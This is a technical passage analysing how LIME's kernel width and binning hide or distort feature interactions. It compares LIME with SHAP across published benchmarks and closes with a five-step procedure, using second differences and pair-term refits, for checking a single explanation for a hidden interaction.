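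Adding columns makes this worse, even if the model ignores them. LIME gives these unused columns coefficients of zero, but they increase the default kernel width, which lowers q. With eight unused columns added, x₁ and x₂ each get a coefficient of 0.017 instead of 0.09.

Switching to LIME's decile option doesn't help, because the instance's bin then holds only a tenth of each column and samples land in it less often. For two columns at the default kernel width, q drops to 0.15 and each attribution to 0.05, while f averages 0.81 in the new top cell. Finer bins locate each input more precisely but make the explanation less local in all the other inputs, on which the interaction depends.

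LIME may not list two interacting inputs. For example, a model for a 12-column table might output x₁·x₂ plus 0.05 times each of the other ten columns. If the instance is in the top bin of every column, LIME gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 0.014 each and the other ten columns weights of 0.05 each. By default, the tabular explainer shows only the ten features with the largest weights, so it will usually leave out x₁ and x₂. But when x₂ is 0.75, moving x₁ from −0.75 to 0.75 changes the output 15 times as much as the same move in any of the other ten columns.

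Rare values reduce q further. If the instance's occupation accounts for 2% of the training data, its keep probability in a 12-column table is also about 2%. Any interaction between age and that occupation then has almost no influence on the attribution of age. Explanations often matter most for people with unusual values, but theirs are the ones that, under the default settings, come closest to describing how the model treats everyone else.

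### Attributions caused by distant regions

In the product example, an interaction is present at the instance, but LIME's attributions barely reflect it. LIME can also give a column a clear attribution even though changing that column alone would not change the model's prediction.

Suppose f is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both in their top quarter and 0 otherwise, and the instance has x₁ in the top quarter and x₂ in the bottom quarter. Changing x₁ alone leaves the output at 0. At the default kernel width for two columns, LIME still gives x₁ a weight of +0.22, and it gives x₂ a weight of −0.11.

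The positive attribution of x₁ comes from samples far from the instance. When x₂ is drawn from its top quarter, having x₁ in its top quarter raises the output from 0 to 1. The instance has x₁ in the range where f can be 1, but not x₂, so LIME gives x₁ a positive attribution. Only x₂ could change the prediction by itself, yet its attribution is half the size of x₁'s. As the kernel narrows, the attribution of x₁ falls to zero and that of x₂ approaches −0.33, the correct value for moving x₂ to a random other bin.

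*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* derives this behaviour for any rectangular region and extends it to decision trees. A tree divides the input space into rectangles and gives each a constant output, so it is a sum of functions that are each constant on one rectangle and zero elsewhere. A random forest averages many trees, so an attribution for a forest can combine contributions from thousands of rectangles, many of them far from the instance.

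Smooth models have the same problem. Some methods, including support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, predict by adding up bell-shaped bumps. Each bump is a product of one factor per column, so Proposition 5 applies. For example, a bump f of height 1, centred at (0.75, 0.75) with a standard deviation of 0.25, is below one ten-millionth and practically flat in every direction at the instance (0.75, −0.75). With inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], LIME's default settings still give x₁ a coefficient of about +0.18 and x₂ about −0.12.

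Garreau and von Luxburg call these results artefacts. In the rectangle example, the +0.22 for x₁ looks just like the effect of a feature that raises the output by itself, and the list of attributions doesn't show that a high output also requires a second condition. The number may still be useful to a reader who wants to know which conditions are already met, since x₁ does meet one of the two.

### Sign changes and the case for wide kernels

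An attribution can change sign as the width varies. Suppose that, in the product example, x₁ is still spread evenly over [−1, 1] but x₂ is spread evenly over [−1.2, 0.8], so that the bin means of x₂ are −0.95, −0.45, 0.05 and 0.55. For an instance in the top bin of both features, the attribution of x₁ is q − 0.45. It is +0.26 at ν = 0.5, crosses zero near ν = 0.75 and is −0.11 at the default width. It is negative there even though x₂ is positive throughout the instance's cell, so raising x₁ raises the output.

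With the default kernel, as with words, a sign change that isn't sampling noise is evidence of an interaction. That inference fails for other kernels. In their earlier paper, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed a version that keeps the bins but measures the Euclidean distance between the original numbers. They proved that even for linear models, some kernel widths make an important feature's attribution vanish.

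If LIME weights samples by their distance in the original feature values, a narrow kernel can reverse the sign of an attribution. For example, in a standard normal column, an instance at 0.6 lies near the upper edge of the bin from 0 to 0.67. With a narrow kernel, most of the nearby samples outside the bin have higher values, so being in the bin is associated with a lower x, and a model with slope +1 gets a negative attribution. With a wide kernel, samples from the lower half of the data pull the outside average down, and the attribution is positive. The sign changes at a kernel width of about 0.88. LIME's default avoids this problem by basing distance on the number of columns in which a sample falls outside the instance's bin.

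Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels. A good practical reason is that narrow ones give almost no weight to nearly all the samples. With ten columns and ν = 0.5, 5,000 samples have an effective size of about 3. At the default width, the effective size is about 4,900, and the ridge penalty hardly shrinks the coefficients. Wide kernels also remove the sign changes, and for an additive model they give the same answer with less noise.

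For x₁·x₂ with both inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], however, a very wide kernel gives zero attributions in all 16 cells, including those where f averages 0.56 or −0.56. The explanation is stable because it no longer depends on local behaviour. Kopper saw the same drift towards a global average without binning. Following the advice therefore does no harm when there are no interactions, but it averages any interactions over the whole dataset. Users usually don't know in advance whether the model has interactions.

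Narrowing the kernel is realistic only for tables with few columns. With two columns, one sample in 16 shares both of the instance's bins, so 5,000 samples are plenty. With ten columns, only about one in a million shares all ten bins, and about 30 in a million differ in at most one. LIME would then need a sampler that draws the instance's bins more often, and the default settings don't provide one.

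### How well the default fits a real model

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured LIME's fit on a random forest of 200 trees that uses 12 columns of US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel explained the forest's predictions for 120 people, using 5,000 samples per explanation and repeating the main runs with five random seeds. With binning turned off, the median R² was 0.545, and 20.3% of explanations scored below 0.5. With LIME's default binning, the median rose to about 0.62.

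So the forest's predicted probabilities are far from a weighted sum in either version, but interactions don't account for all of the missing 38%. A surrogate for bins, unlike one for words, also misses all the variation within the instance's bin and among the other three bins. The earlier Garreau and von Luxburg paper proves that in its version of binned LIME, the error generally doesn't shrink to zero even for a linear model.

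A low R² under the default settings is by itself weak evidence of interactions, because even a linear model can produce one. For f(x) = x with evenly spread data and a very wide kernel, R² is 0.56 if the instance is in the top bin and 0.06 if it is in the next one down.

The two surrogates use different features and approximate the forest over different samples, so the rise in R² from 0.545 to 0.62 doesn't show that binning makes explanations more accurate. Patel describes the higher score as a better fit obtained by explaining binned features instead of raw ones, and warns that R² doesn't guarantee that an explanation is sound.

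Another part of the experiment supports that warning. Patel turned off LIME's own binning and grouped the ages into bins before passing them to the unchanged forest. With three equally wide bins, age's attribution moved about three times as much as between two runs on unchanged data, while the median R² stayed at 0.544. In four of the six groupings, the attribution moved no more than between repeated runs. Patel tested one forest on one dataset and measured how the explanations changed, but did not check whether any of them was right.

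In the LIME repository's roadmap, the developers describe binning as "definitely more interpretable" but list finding better alternatives as a goal, along with finding better ways to sample around a data point.

Users can turn binning off by setting discretize_continuous to False, but this alone doesn't make the explanation local. With 12 columns, the default kernel width is 2.6 standard deviations, which puts the centre of the neighbourhood 87% of the way from the instance to the mean of the training data. To centre the neighbourhood on the instance, users also need to set sample_around_instance to True. This setting is off by default and has no effect while binning is on.

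## How LIME scores on models whose interactions are known

To mark an explanation right or wrong, researchers need a model whose behaviour they already know. They usually write a formula that contains an interaction, then explain either the formula itself or a model trained on data generated from it. In most of these tests, LIME scores well below SHAP once features interact. The gap is partly real and partly a result of how the tests define a correct attribution.

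### An early test with planted products

Hall (2019), *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, tests LIME on simulated records labelled 1 if x₁x₄ + |x₈|x₉² was at least 0.42 and 0 otherwise. Hall added eight noise features, flipped about 15% of the labels and trained gradient-boosted trees on the data, then ran LIME on the records at the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile of the model's predictions. The surrogates' R² values were 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40, respectively. For the 90th-percentile record, a noise feature received the largest attribution, even though the surrogate's prediction (0.86) was close to the model's (0.82).

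Three records are weak evidence. The trees may also have learned to use that noise feature from the flipped labels, in which case LIME described the model correctly even though its explanation didn't match the formula. Hall mentions both possibilities. The same ambiguity affects every test that plants an interaction in data and then explains a model trained on it.

### Four explanations of one Titanic passenger

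Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict survival on the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival, compared with an average of about 41%. They explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down. Break Down starts from the average prediction, fixes the features at the passenger's values one at a time, and records how the average changes at each step. Its results can depend on the order of the steps, and Shapley values are the averages of these results over all orders.

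| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down (sex, class, age) | Break Down (sex, age, class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | +0.41 | +0.81 | +0.27 |
| Sex | +0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Class | −0.03 | +0.24 | −0.07 | +0.48 |

Second class lowers the boy's predicted chances by 7 points if his age is unknown, because most second-class passengers were adults, but raises them by 48 points once his age is fixed. The gap of about 55 points is a second difference between age and class, averaged over the data with sex fixed. It is as large as the difference between the boy's prediction and the average.

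The LIME column is weaker evidence. All three of its signs are the opposite of SHAP's, and its weight for sex implies that being male raises the chance of survival, which neither Break Down order supports. The table may list LIME's weights for dying instead of surviving. If the signs were flipped, LIME's weights would differ from SHAP's only in size. A weight of −0.41 for sex would then be expected from a wide neighbourhood made up mostly of adults.

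To find such interactions automatically, Gosiewska and Biecek propose iBreakDown. It scores each feature by how far the average prediction moves when that feature alone is fixed, and each pair by

E[f | both fixed] − E[f | first fixed] − E[f | second fixed] + E[f]

This is the second difference again, except that "off" now means averaging over the data. iBreakDown sorts the features and pairs by the size of their scores and works down the list, skipping any item that contains a feature it has already used. It then computes contributions in that order, as Break Down does.

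For the boy, age and class enter as a pair and contribute +53.5 points. The contributions must still total about 56 points, so sex contributes roughly +2, compared with −19 when it came first. Sex must therefore also interact with age or class, but iBreakDown uses each feature only once and can't show a second interaction that shares a feature with the first. Averaging can also hide interactions. If three independent inputs are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, every pair score for the product x₁x₂x₃ is zero.

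### How often local interactions occur

Gosiewska and Biecek then ran iBreakDown on 28 public classification datasets. For each one they trained a random forest and three gradient boosting models, with trees one, two and three splits deep, and explained 50 predictions per model. They write that about 71% of the 5,600 explanations contain interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 2,036, or 36%.

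| Model | Explanations with at least one interaction |
|---|---|
| Boosting, depth 1 | 15% |
| Boosting, depth 2 | 33% |
| Boosting, depth 3 | 46% |
| Random forest | 51% |

The first row should be zero if the depth-1 models are additive, since a tree with a single split can't combine features. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute the detections to correlations in the data. But if iBreakDown fixes a feature by overwriting its column, the pair score of an additive function is exactly zero however correlated the inputs are, so correlation can't be the reason. The output scale is a likelier cause, because boosted classifiers usually add up their trees in log-odds, and converting the sum to a probability creates interactions. If that is the cause, the detections are correct for the predicted probabilities.

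It is hard to tell from the other rows how often important interactions occur. An explanation includes a pair of features only if the pair scores higher than each feature alone, so the count misses many weaker interactions. But the published algorithm sets no minimum score, so the count can also include pairs of nearly irrelevant features.

### Two thousand formulas and summed attributions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) ran the largest test, in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?* They generated 2,000 formulas, each a sum of terms with one, two or three features. They applied LIME, SHAP and three other methods directly to these formulas instead of to trained models, so they knew the exact contribution of every term.

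A method that gives one number per feature has no single number to compare with a joint term such as x₁x₂. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group terms that share features, directly or through other terms, and compare the total attribution of each group's features with the total value of its terms. For x₁x₂ + x₃², they compare the sum of the attributions of x₁ and x₂ with the value of x₁x₂, and the attribution of x₃ with the value of x₃². If the formula also contained x₂x₃, all three features would be in one group. The error is the cosine distance between the vectors of true and estimated totals, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

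Errors grew for all five methods as the formulas gained features, interactions and features per interaction, and SHAP had the smallest errors. But LIME produced explanations for only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. It often failed because its perturbed samples fell outside the range where a formula is defined. The average errors therefore cover different sets of formulas. LIME seems to improve as features are added because the large formulas it could explain were the simpler ones.

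The paper also includes models with a known additive structure, trained on real data. Some are spline models, which add up smooth curves, and others are neural networks built as sums of smaller networks. The last column below gives the paper's measure of how closely a model's terms correspond to single features. It is 1 if every term has one feature and 0.5 if every term is a separate pair of features.

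| Data | Model | LIME error | SHAP error | Match to single features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | splines | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.979 |
| Boston house prices | network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.979 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | splines | 0.781 | 0.000 | 0.971 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | network | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.971 |
| FICO (credit) | splines | 0.949 | 0.003 | 0.659 |
| FICO (credit) | network | 0.193 | 0.001 | 0.659 |
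| MNIST (digits) | convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.500 |

Interactions probably don't explain most of LIME's error here. On COMPAS, nearly every term has a single feature, yet LIME's error is 0.781 on the spline model and 0.062 on the network, which has the same groups of features. On the digits, where every term has two features, LIME does better than on any of the spline models. Curved main effects and the default kernel width are more plausible causes of the large errors.

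The scoring also favours SHAP. Exact Shapley values for a group add up to the group's true contribution minus its average over the data, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back before comparing. Exact Shapley values would therefore get a perfect score on every formula in the test, whatever its interactions. SHAP's errors measure only how well the software estimates Shapley values, but they can still be large. On one formula containing x₄/x₁, the average distance was 0.49.

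LIME gets no such correction. Its contribution for a feature is the coefficient times the feature's value, and the intercept is not assigned to any group. For x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), a surrogate centred on the instance has slopes of 3 and 2, so each feature contributes 6 and the total is 12, but the true value is 6. The surrogate's prediction is exact at that point because its intercept of −6 reduces the total to 6.

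A correct total is also no evidence that a method has found the interaction. Attributions of 3 and 3, 6 and 0, or 106 and −100 would all get a perfect score for this product. Carmichael and Scheirer warn about this and introduced the match measure to flag cases where a good score means little.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests score each feature separately. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, simulated three-class problems with 20 features and trained a neural network on each. Five features mattered in the linear problem and six in the interaction problem, where the class scores were x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄. LIME and SHAP ran with default-style settings. The table's chance column gives the expected result for a random ranking, except in the last row, where it gives the expected result for equal attributions to all 20 features.

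| Measure | Linear: LIME | Linear: SHAP | Products: LIME | Products: SHAP | Products: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the truth | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Share of the relevant features ranked on top | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Share of attribution given to noise features | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

LIME did slightly better than SHAP on the linear problem by the first two measures, but only a little better than chance on the products. This fits the theory for products in a wide table under the default settings. But the network reached 100% accuracy on noisy training labels, so it probably uses the noise features to some extent, and an explanation that includes them isn't entirely wrong.

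Katakam also tested the methods on real income and credit data by removing the features that each method ranked highest on average and retraining the model. All five methods scored within 0.01 of each other, and LIME scored best on the credit data. Averaging over many records may remove most of the differences between methods that appear in single explanations.

In *Explanations Go Linear*, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper drop for LIME. They applied LIME and SHAP to three kinds of tree ensemble on simulated datasets with four features. On the dataset with no planted interaction, the rank correlation with the declared order of importance was 0.99 for LIME and about 0.26 for SHAP. On a three-class dataset in which two features interact, the correlation fell to 0.01 for LIME and about 0.2 for SHAP.

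However, the declared order is the same for every record, whereas SHAP's attribution for a feature depends on the record and can be close to zero even for the most important feature. A low score therefore doesn't mean that SHAP misdescribed the prediction. Which method scores higher also depends on the measure. On a second interaction dataset, with eight classes, SHAP scored higher on the order of the features (0.12 to 0.16 against LIME's 0.08), but LIME scored higher on the similarity of the attributions to the declared values (0.24 to 0.27 against SHAP's 0.08 to 0.14).

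In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) tests whether methods that score pairs of features can identify the interacting pair, which none of the tests above measures. The test uses formulas with known interactions, including x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, an exclusive OR and a product that is active only when a fifth feature is high. Oh scored the pairs first on the formulas and then on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on their output. k-SII, a pairwise extension of Shapley values, found all the interacting pairs in the formulas and 94% to 95% of them in the trained models. Oh's own method found 86% to 91%. Single-feature attributions from LIME or SHAP can't be tested this way because they contain no scores for pairs.

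Even a correct pair score may not show the type of interaction. Suppose two inputs are each high half the time. For an OR with both inputs high, the averaged score that iBreakDown uses is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. For an AND with only the first input high, it is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25, also −0.25. In the OR, either input is enough, while in the AND, the low input stops the high one from having any effect. Oh distinguished these cases about three quarters of the time by also checking whether the remaining features alone reproduce the lost effect.

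### Which attribution is the correct one

Katakam defines a feature's correct attribution as the slope of the true formula with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's value. *CAS* (2026) plants interactions between three on/off treatments and uses the exact Shapley values, computed from all eight combinations, as the correct attributions. The two definitions give different attributions when features interact.

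Take f = x₁x₂ + x₃, with independent inputs that average zero, at the point (1.5, 1, 1), where the output is 2.5.

| Definition | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output if this feature alone returns to its average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Rise in output if this feature alone leaves its average | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For this function, the first row also equals the slope times the value, which Katakam treats as the ground truth. By that standard, x₁ matters more than x₃, so exact Shapley values would rank the features in the wrong order. If the Shapley values are the ground truth, the first row is wrong instead. Only the Shapley values add up to 2.5, but that is a reason to prefer them only if the user needs a total. Someone who wants to know what happens when only x₁ changes needs the first row.

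LIME can reproduce all three rows, depending on its kernel width. If the samples come from a standard normal distribution, and the contribution is again the coefficient times the value, a very narrow kernel gives the first row, a width of 1 gives the second and a very wide kernel gives the third. A benchmark that fixes one row as the truth therefore partly tests whether LIME's kernel width suits that row. With on/off features, the score similarly depends on the probability of keeping each feature. For an AND, LIME matches the Shapley values when that probability is 0.5. At 0.9 it comes closer to the effect of removing either feature, so it would lose points under the rule in *CAS*.

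Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, build neural networks by hand so that the model can't differ from the intended formula. In one network, an on/off feature sets the weight of a numeric one, much as the importance of salary for a credit score might depend on whether the applicant is young or old. Knowing how the model works still doesn't determine how to divide a joint effect among its inputs. They specify correct attributions for AND and for OR, but not for Boolean formulas in general.

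Sarpong and Commey point out that LIME's kernel doesn't satisfy the axioms that define Shapley values, so LIME and SHAP should be expected to differ, and a difference isn't by itself an error in either. The fairest way to rank them is by a result that doesn't depend on the definition. Under the definitions in all three rows, a feature that the model ignores would get zero, so the attribution to noise features in Katakam's product problem (63% for LIME, 50% for SHAP) is better evidence than the rank correlations. It suggests that default LIME is worse than SHAP at finding which features take part in an interaction. Neither Katakam nor Carmichael and Scheirer tuned the kernel width, so their results don't show how LIME would compare with a well-chosen neighbourhood.

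## Checking one explanation for a hidden interaction

Benchmark scores are averages over many models, so they can't settle whether one particular explanation hides an interaction. A reader who can still query f can test that directly. The five steps below use a model with three on/off features, all on in the instance:

f = 0.2 + 0.3z₁ + 0.3z₂ − 0.5z₁z₂ + 0.1z₃

Features 1 and 2 each raise the output by 0.3 on their own, but together they raise it by only 0.1. The output at the instance is 0.4, and switching off feature 1 alone raises it to 0.6. With a very wide kernel, LIME gives features 1 and 2 attributions of 0.05 each and feature 3 an attribution of 0.10. A reader would wrongly conclude from these attributions that all three features support the prediction and that feature 3 matters most.

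Eight queries would be enough to test every combination of features in this model, but a model with 20 features would have over a million combinations, so the steps use samples and a few targeted queries.

It helps to first refit the surrogate with all the features and no ridge penalty, to rule out the feature cap and the penalty as causes of a poor fit. In the LIME package, this means setting feature_selection to 'none' and passing an ordinary linear regression as model_regressor.

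### Step 1: measure R² on fresh samples

To check an explanation, one can draw new samples in which each feature is on with probability q, query f on them, and compute the surrogate's R² with equal weights. The weights are equal because this sampling scheme, GLIME-Binomial from Tan and colleagues, already builds in the kernel weights. In the example, the R² estimated from 500 queries is within about 0.03 of its true value.

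At q = 0.5, R² is 0.19, so the surrogate leaves 81% of the variance unexplained. That variance must come from interactions, because the features are on/off and the surrogate uses all of them. An R² this low is a reason to doubt the attributions.

A high R² is less reassuring. R² is 0.71 at q = 0.9 and 0.97 at q = 0.99, although the second difference between features 1 and 2 is −0.5 at every q. The interaction leaves a residual variance of 0.25[q(1 − q)]², while the variance the surrogate explains is proportional to q(1 − q). The residual therefore shrinks faster as q approaches 1. The interaction matters less to the fit because fewer samples lack both features: one in four at q = 0.5, but one in 10,000 at q = 0.99.

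A surrogate that fits better can also predict a particular change less accurately. At q = 0.9, the attributions of features 1 and 2 are −0.15 each, so the surrogate predicts that switching both off will raise the output by 0.3, but the output falls by 0.1. The surrogate at q = 0.5 predicts this change exactly. However, it also predicts that switching off either feature alone will lower the output by 0.05, and the output instead rises by 0.2.

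ELI5's documentation warns that a high score may only mean the area around the example is too small to be interesting. A strong main effect can also hide an interaction. Adding 0.4z₄ to the example function raises R² at q = 0.5 from 0.19 to 0.74 without changing the effects of features 1 and 2.

Some recent applied work ignores these limits. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, takes a high local R² to mean that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. It also averages R² over all test cases, which can hide a bad explanation. For example, if nine explanations have an R² of 0.95 and a tenth has 0.19, the average is still 0.87.

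### What fidelity leaves out

A surrogate can fit f closely and still miss the part of f that makes f worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) defines a "linearity score", λ(f), as the R² of the best linear approximation to a neural network's predictions. This is the same measure as LIME's local fidelity, but computed over the whole data distribution.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92. The network explained 87% of the variance in actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on the data explained 78%. The network did better because of non-linear behaviour, which the surrogate can't represent. A residual of 8% can therefore include everything that distinguishes a network from a simpler model.

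The surrogate explained only 67% of the variance in actual costs, 11 points less than the other linear model, which is harder to interpret. If both were least-squares fits to the same records and were scored on those records, the gap could be this large only if most of the network's remaining error were a linear function of the inputs. A network should have learned that linear relationship easily, so some of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh trained or scored the models.

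A second experiment trained a network, f, to predict California house prices, using districts in the middle 80% of the income range. λ was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest 10% of districts. The surrogate predicted prices much worse than f in the middle range but better than f in the richest districts, where f was less accurate. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate agrees with f, not with actual prices.

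We can still use R² to judge an explanation of f, but a good fit isn't evidence about the world, and a poor fit can occur without an interaction. In Eshbaugh's synthetic test, a network learned the curve x·sin(x) almost perfectly but had a λ of −0.01, even though it had only one input and so could not contain an interaction.

### Step 2: repeat with new seeds, then vary the kernel width

The first step is to measure how much the attributions change when only the random seed changes. *S-LIME* (2021) explained one prediction of a 500-tree random forest 100 times, requesting five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. A coefficient can therefore change because LIME selected a different set of features, which is another reason to fit all the features before comparing widths.

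*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable if repeated runs under the same conditions are statistically equal. Ten runs are usually enough for a rough estimate of the noise, but they take 50,000 queries at the package's default of 5,000 samples per run for tabular data. Another way takes only 5,000 queries: split one batch into ten parts, fit each part separately and divide the spread of each coefficient across the parts by √10.

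The number of samples needed also depends on the features. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) found that the choice of segmentation affected LIME's consistency on scanned documents more than any other setting it tested. Explanations needed fewer samples to stabilise with a few regions that followed the document's layout than with many small ones.

The next step is to refit the surrogate at several kernel widths. The table gives the large-sample results for the example, where ν is the width in the kernel exp(−k/(2ν²)) and k is the number of features that are off.

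| Keep probability q | Kernel width ν | Attribution of features 1 and 2 | Attribution of feature 3 | R² | Surrogate at the instance (f = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | very wide | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.525 |
| 0.6 | 1.11 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.480 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.445 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.405 |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | −0.195 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.400 |

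The β_j formula gives feature 1 an attribution of 0.3 − 0.5q, which changes sign at q = 0.6. With 1,000 samples per fit, the attribution's typical error is about 0.008 at q = 0.5 and 0.014 at q = 0.9. The attribution falls by 0.20 between those two widths, which is far too much to be noise.

For on/off features, attributions that change with width by more than the noise are evidence of an interaction, because an additive f gives the same attributions at every width. The ridge penalty can also change the attributions by shrinking the coefficients at narrow widths, which may be why Mardaoui and Garreau found smaller coefficients than their theory predicted for linear text models at a small width. The penalty is a less likely explanation when an attribution changes sign.

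The sweep can also suggest which features interact. If f contains only main effects and pairwise interactions, each attribution is a straight line in q. Extending the line for feature 1 back to q = 0 gives its main effect, 0.3, and the slope of −0.5 is the sum of its pair terms. The attributions for features 1 and 2 change together while the one for feature 3 stays constant, so 1 and 2 are the obvious pair to test. With more features, several pairs could produce the same changes. Pair terms of opposite sign can also cancel, so flat lines don't rule out interactions.

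Reweighting the same samples for each width avoids new queries during the sweep, but this works only with few features. In the example, 5,000 samples drawn at q = 0.5 have an effective sample size of about 1,100 when reweighted to q = 0.9. With 20 features, the effective sample size would usually be below 20, too small to estimate 20 attributions, so each width needs its own batch of perhaps 1,000 queries.

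For numeric inputs, a change in attribution with kernel width is much weaker evidence of an interaction, because curvature in a single input also causes it. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) gives an example with two inputs, only one of which affects the class. Class 1 occupies a strip with class 0 on both sides. Near the edges of the strip, LIME's attribution for the relevant input differs considerably between kernel widths of 1 and 2, but it is stable well inside class 0.

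### Step 3: compute second differences for the leading pairs

Choosing pairs by how much their attributions changed in step 2 is better than choosing them by the size of their attributions. At q = 0.6, features 1 and 2 both have attributions of zero, so a search among the top-ranked features would start with feature 3.

For features 1 and 2, with feature 3 on, the second difference is

0.4 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.5

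With feature 3 off, the interaction between features 1 and 2 is 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2, which is also −0.5. The other two pairs have zero interaction in every context. An interaction of −0.5 is large here, because removing either feature alone from the instance changes the output by only 0.2.

Testing one pair takes four queries per context. Testing every pair at the instance takes fewer than four queries per pair, because the pairs share the original prediction and the single removals. With d features, the total is 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 queries, or 56 for ten features and 1,831 for 60 superpixels. The calculation should use the same output scale as the explanation, since a change of scale can create or remove an interaction.

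A second difference of zero at the instance doesn't rule out an interaction elsewhere. In z₁z₂(1 − z₃), for instance, features 1 and 2 interact only when feature 3 is off. Repeating the test with the other features switched on and off at random would soon reveal this interaction. An interaction that requires five other features to be in a particular state is harder to find. Ten random contexts drawn at q = 0.5 would miss it 73% of the time.

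If the second difference changes between contexts, the interaction involves at least one other feature. In that case, a single number for the pair is an average that depends on the neighbourhood.

If a model always returns the same output for the same input, second differences have no sampling noise, so even a tiny one is real, though it may be too small to matter.

### Step 4: refit with the pair term

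A large second difference shows that an interaction exists, but not how much of the surrogate's error it causes. To measure this, one can add the product z₁z₂ as a feature, refit, and compare the two surrogates on samples not used to fit them or choose the pair. The samples from step 2 can be used for fitting, so the only new queries are the few hundred needed for the comparison.

At q = 0.5, adding the product term reduces the mean squared error from 0.0156 to zero and raises R² from 0.19 to 1. Adding z₁z₃ instead would leave the error unchanged. A real model won't give such a clean result, but a large fall in error means the original list left out something important about that pair. If the error barely falls and R² is still low, the surrogate is missing other interactions, or curvature if the inputs are numeric.

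In the new surrogate, the coefficients of features 1 and 2 are both 0.3. Each coefficient is that feature's effect when the other is off, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the feature from the instance.

This test needs a fairly wide neighbourhood. At q = 0.99, there is a 61% chance that all 5,000 samples contain at least one of the two features. In that case z₁z₂ equals z₁ + z₂ − 1 in every sample, and no regression can separate the interaction from the two main effects.

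A more flexible surrogate can also reduce the error, but it makes the cause harder to identify. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compared its method, HF-LIME, with LIME at the default kernel width on two datasets, using three types of classifier. HF-LIME had a significantly lower error in every case. This shows that the linear surrogate missed something, which could be curvature or interactions. Adding one product at a time links any improvement to a specific pair of features.

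### Step 5: compare the two predictions at the instance

The last check needs at most one query to the model. The LIME package returns the surrogate's prediction for the instance as `local_pred`, and the first sample it sends to the model is the instance itself.

In the example, the surrogate at q = 0.5 predicts 0.525 where f is 0.4. The error is 0.5(1 − q)², so it falls to 0.005 at q = 0.9. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) found the same pattern for image classifiers. As LIME's kernel widened, the explanations agreed less well with the model both at the instance and around it.

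A gap that is large compared with the attributions should worry the reader, because the attributions don't account for the prediction they are supposed to explain. Here the gap is 0.125, larger than any of the three attributions. But a small gap doesn't rule out an interaction, because a narrow kernel closes the gap and errors from different interactions can cancel.

### Anchoring and relevance error

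Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) formally require an explanation to agree with the model f at the instance x. They code each on/off feature as +1 or −1 and scale f to lie between −1 and 1. An explanation w is a list of weights, including an intercept, with at most k of them nonzero. It is anchored if w·x = f(x), where w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature's value.

They then distinguish two kinds of error. The fidelity error is the average of ¼[w·z − f(z)]² over all inputs z in the neighbourhood, which is close to what LIME minimises. The relevance error is the average of ¼[f(z) − f(x)]² over only the inputs where w·z = w·x, which the explanation can't distinguish from the instance x. If an explanation attributes a loan approval to income and low debt, the relevance error measures how differently the model treats other applicants with the same income and debt values.

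The two errors can rank explanations differently. Suppose q = 0.5 and the explanation in the three-feature example can list only two features. Listing features 1 and 3 gives an R² of 0.16, while listing features 1 and 2 gives 0.06. But inputs that share features 1 and 3 with the instance have outputs of 0.4 or 0.6, while those that share features 1 and 2 have outputs of 0.4 or 0.3. Features 1 and 3 therefore give the better average fit but four times the relevance error.

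For an anchored explanation, Koriche and colleagues prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

where σ sets how tightly the samples cluster around the instance. Each feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so this is the keep probability q, and the multiplier is q^(−k).

The proof is short. An anchored surrogate predicts f(x) on every input that the explanation can't distinguish from the instance, so its fidelity error on those inputs is the relevance error. They include every input that matches the instance on the k listed features, and these matching inputs have a total probability of at least q^k. The relevance error is therefore at most 1/q^k times the overall fidelity error. With five features, this multiplier is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.9 at σ = 2.

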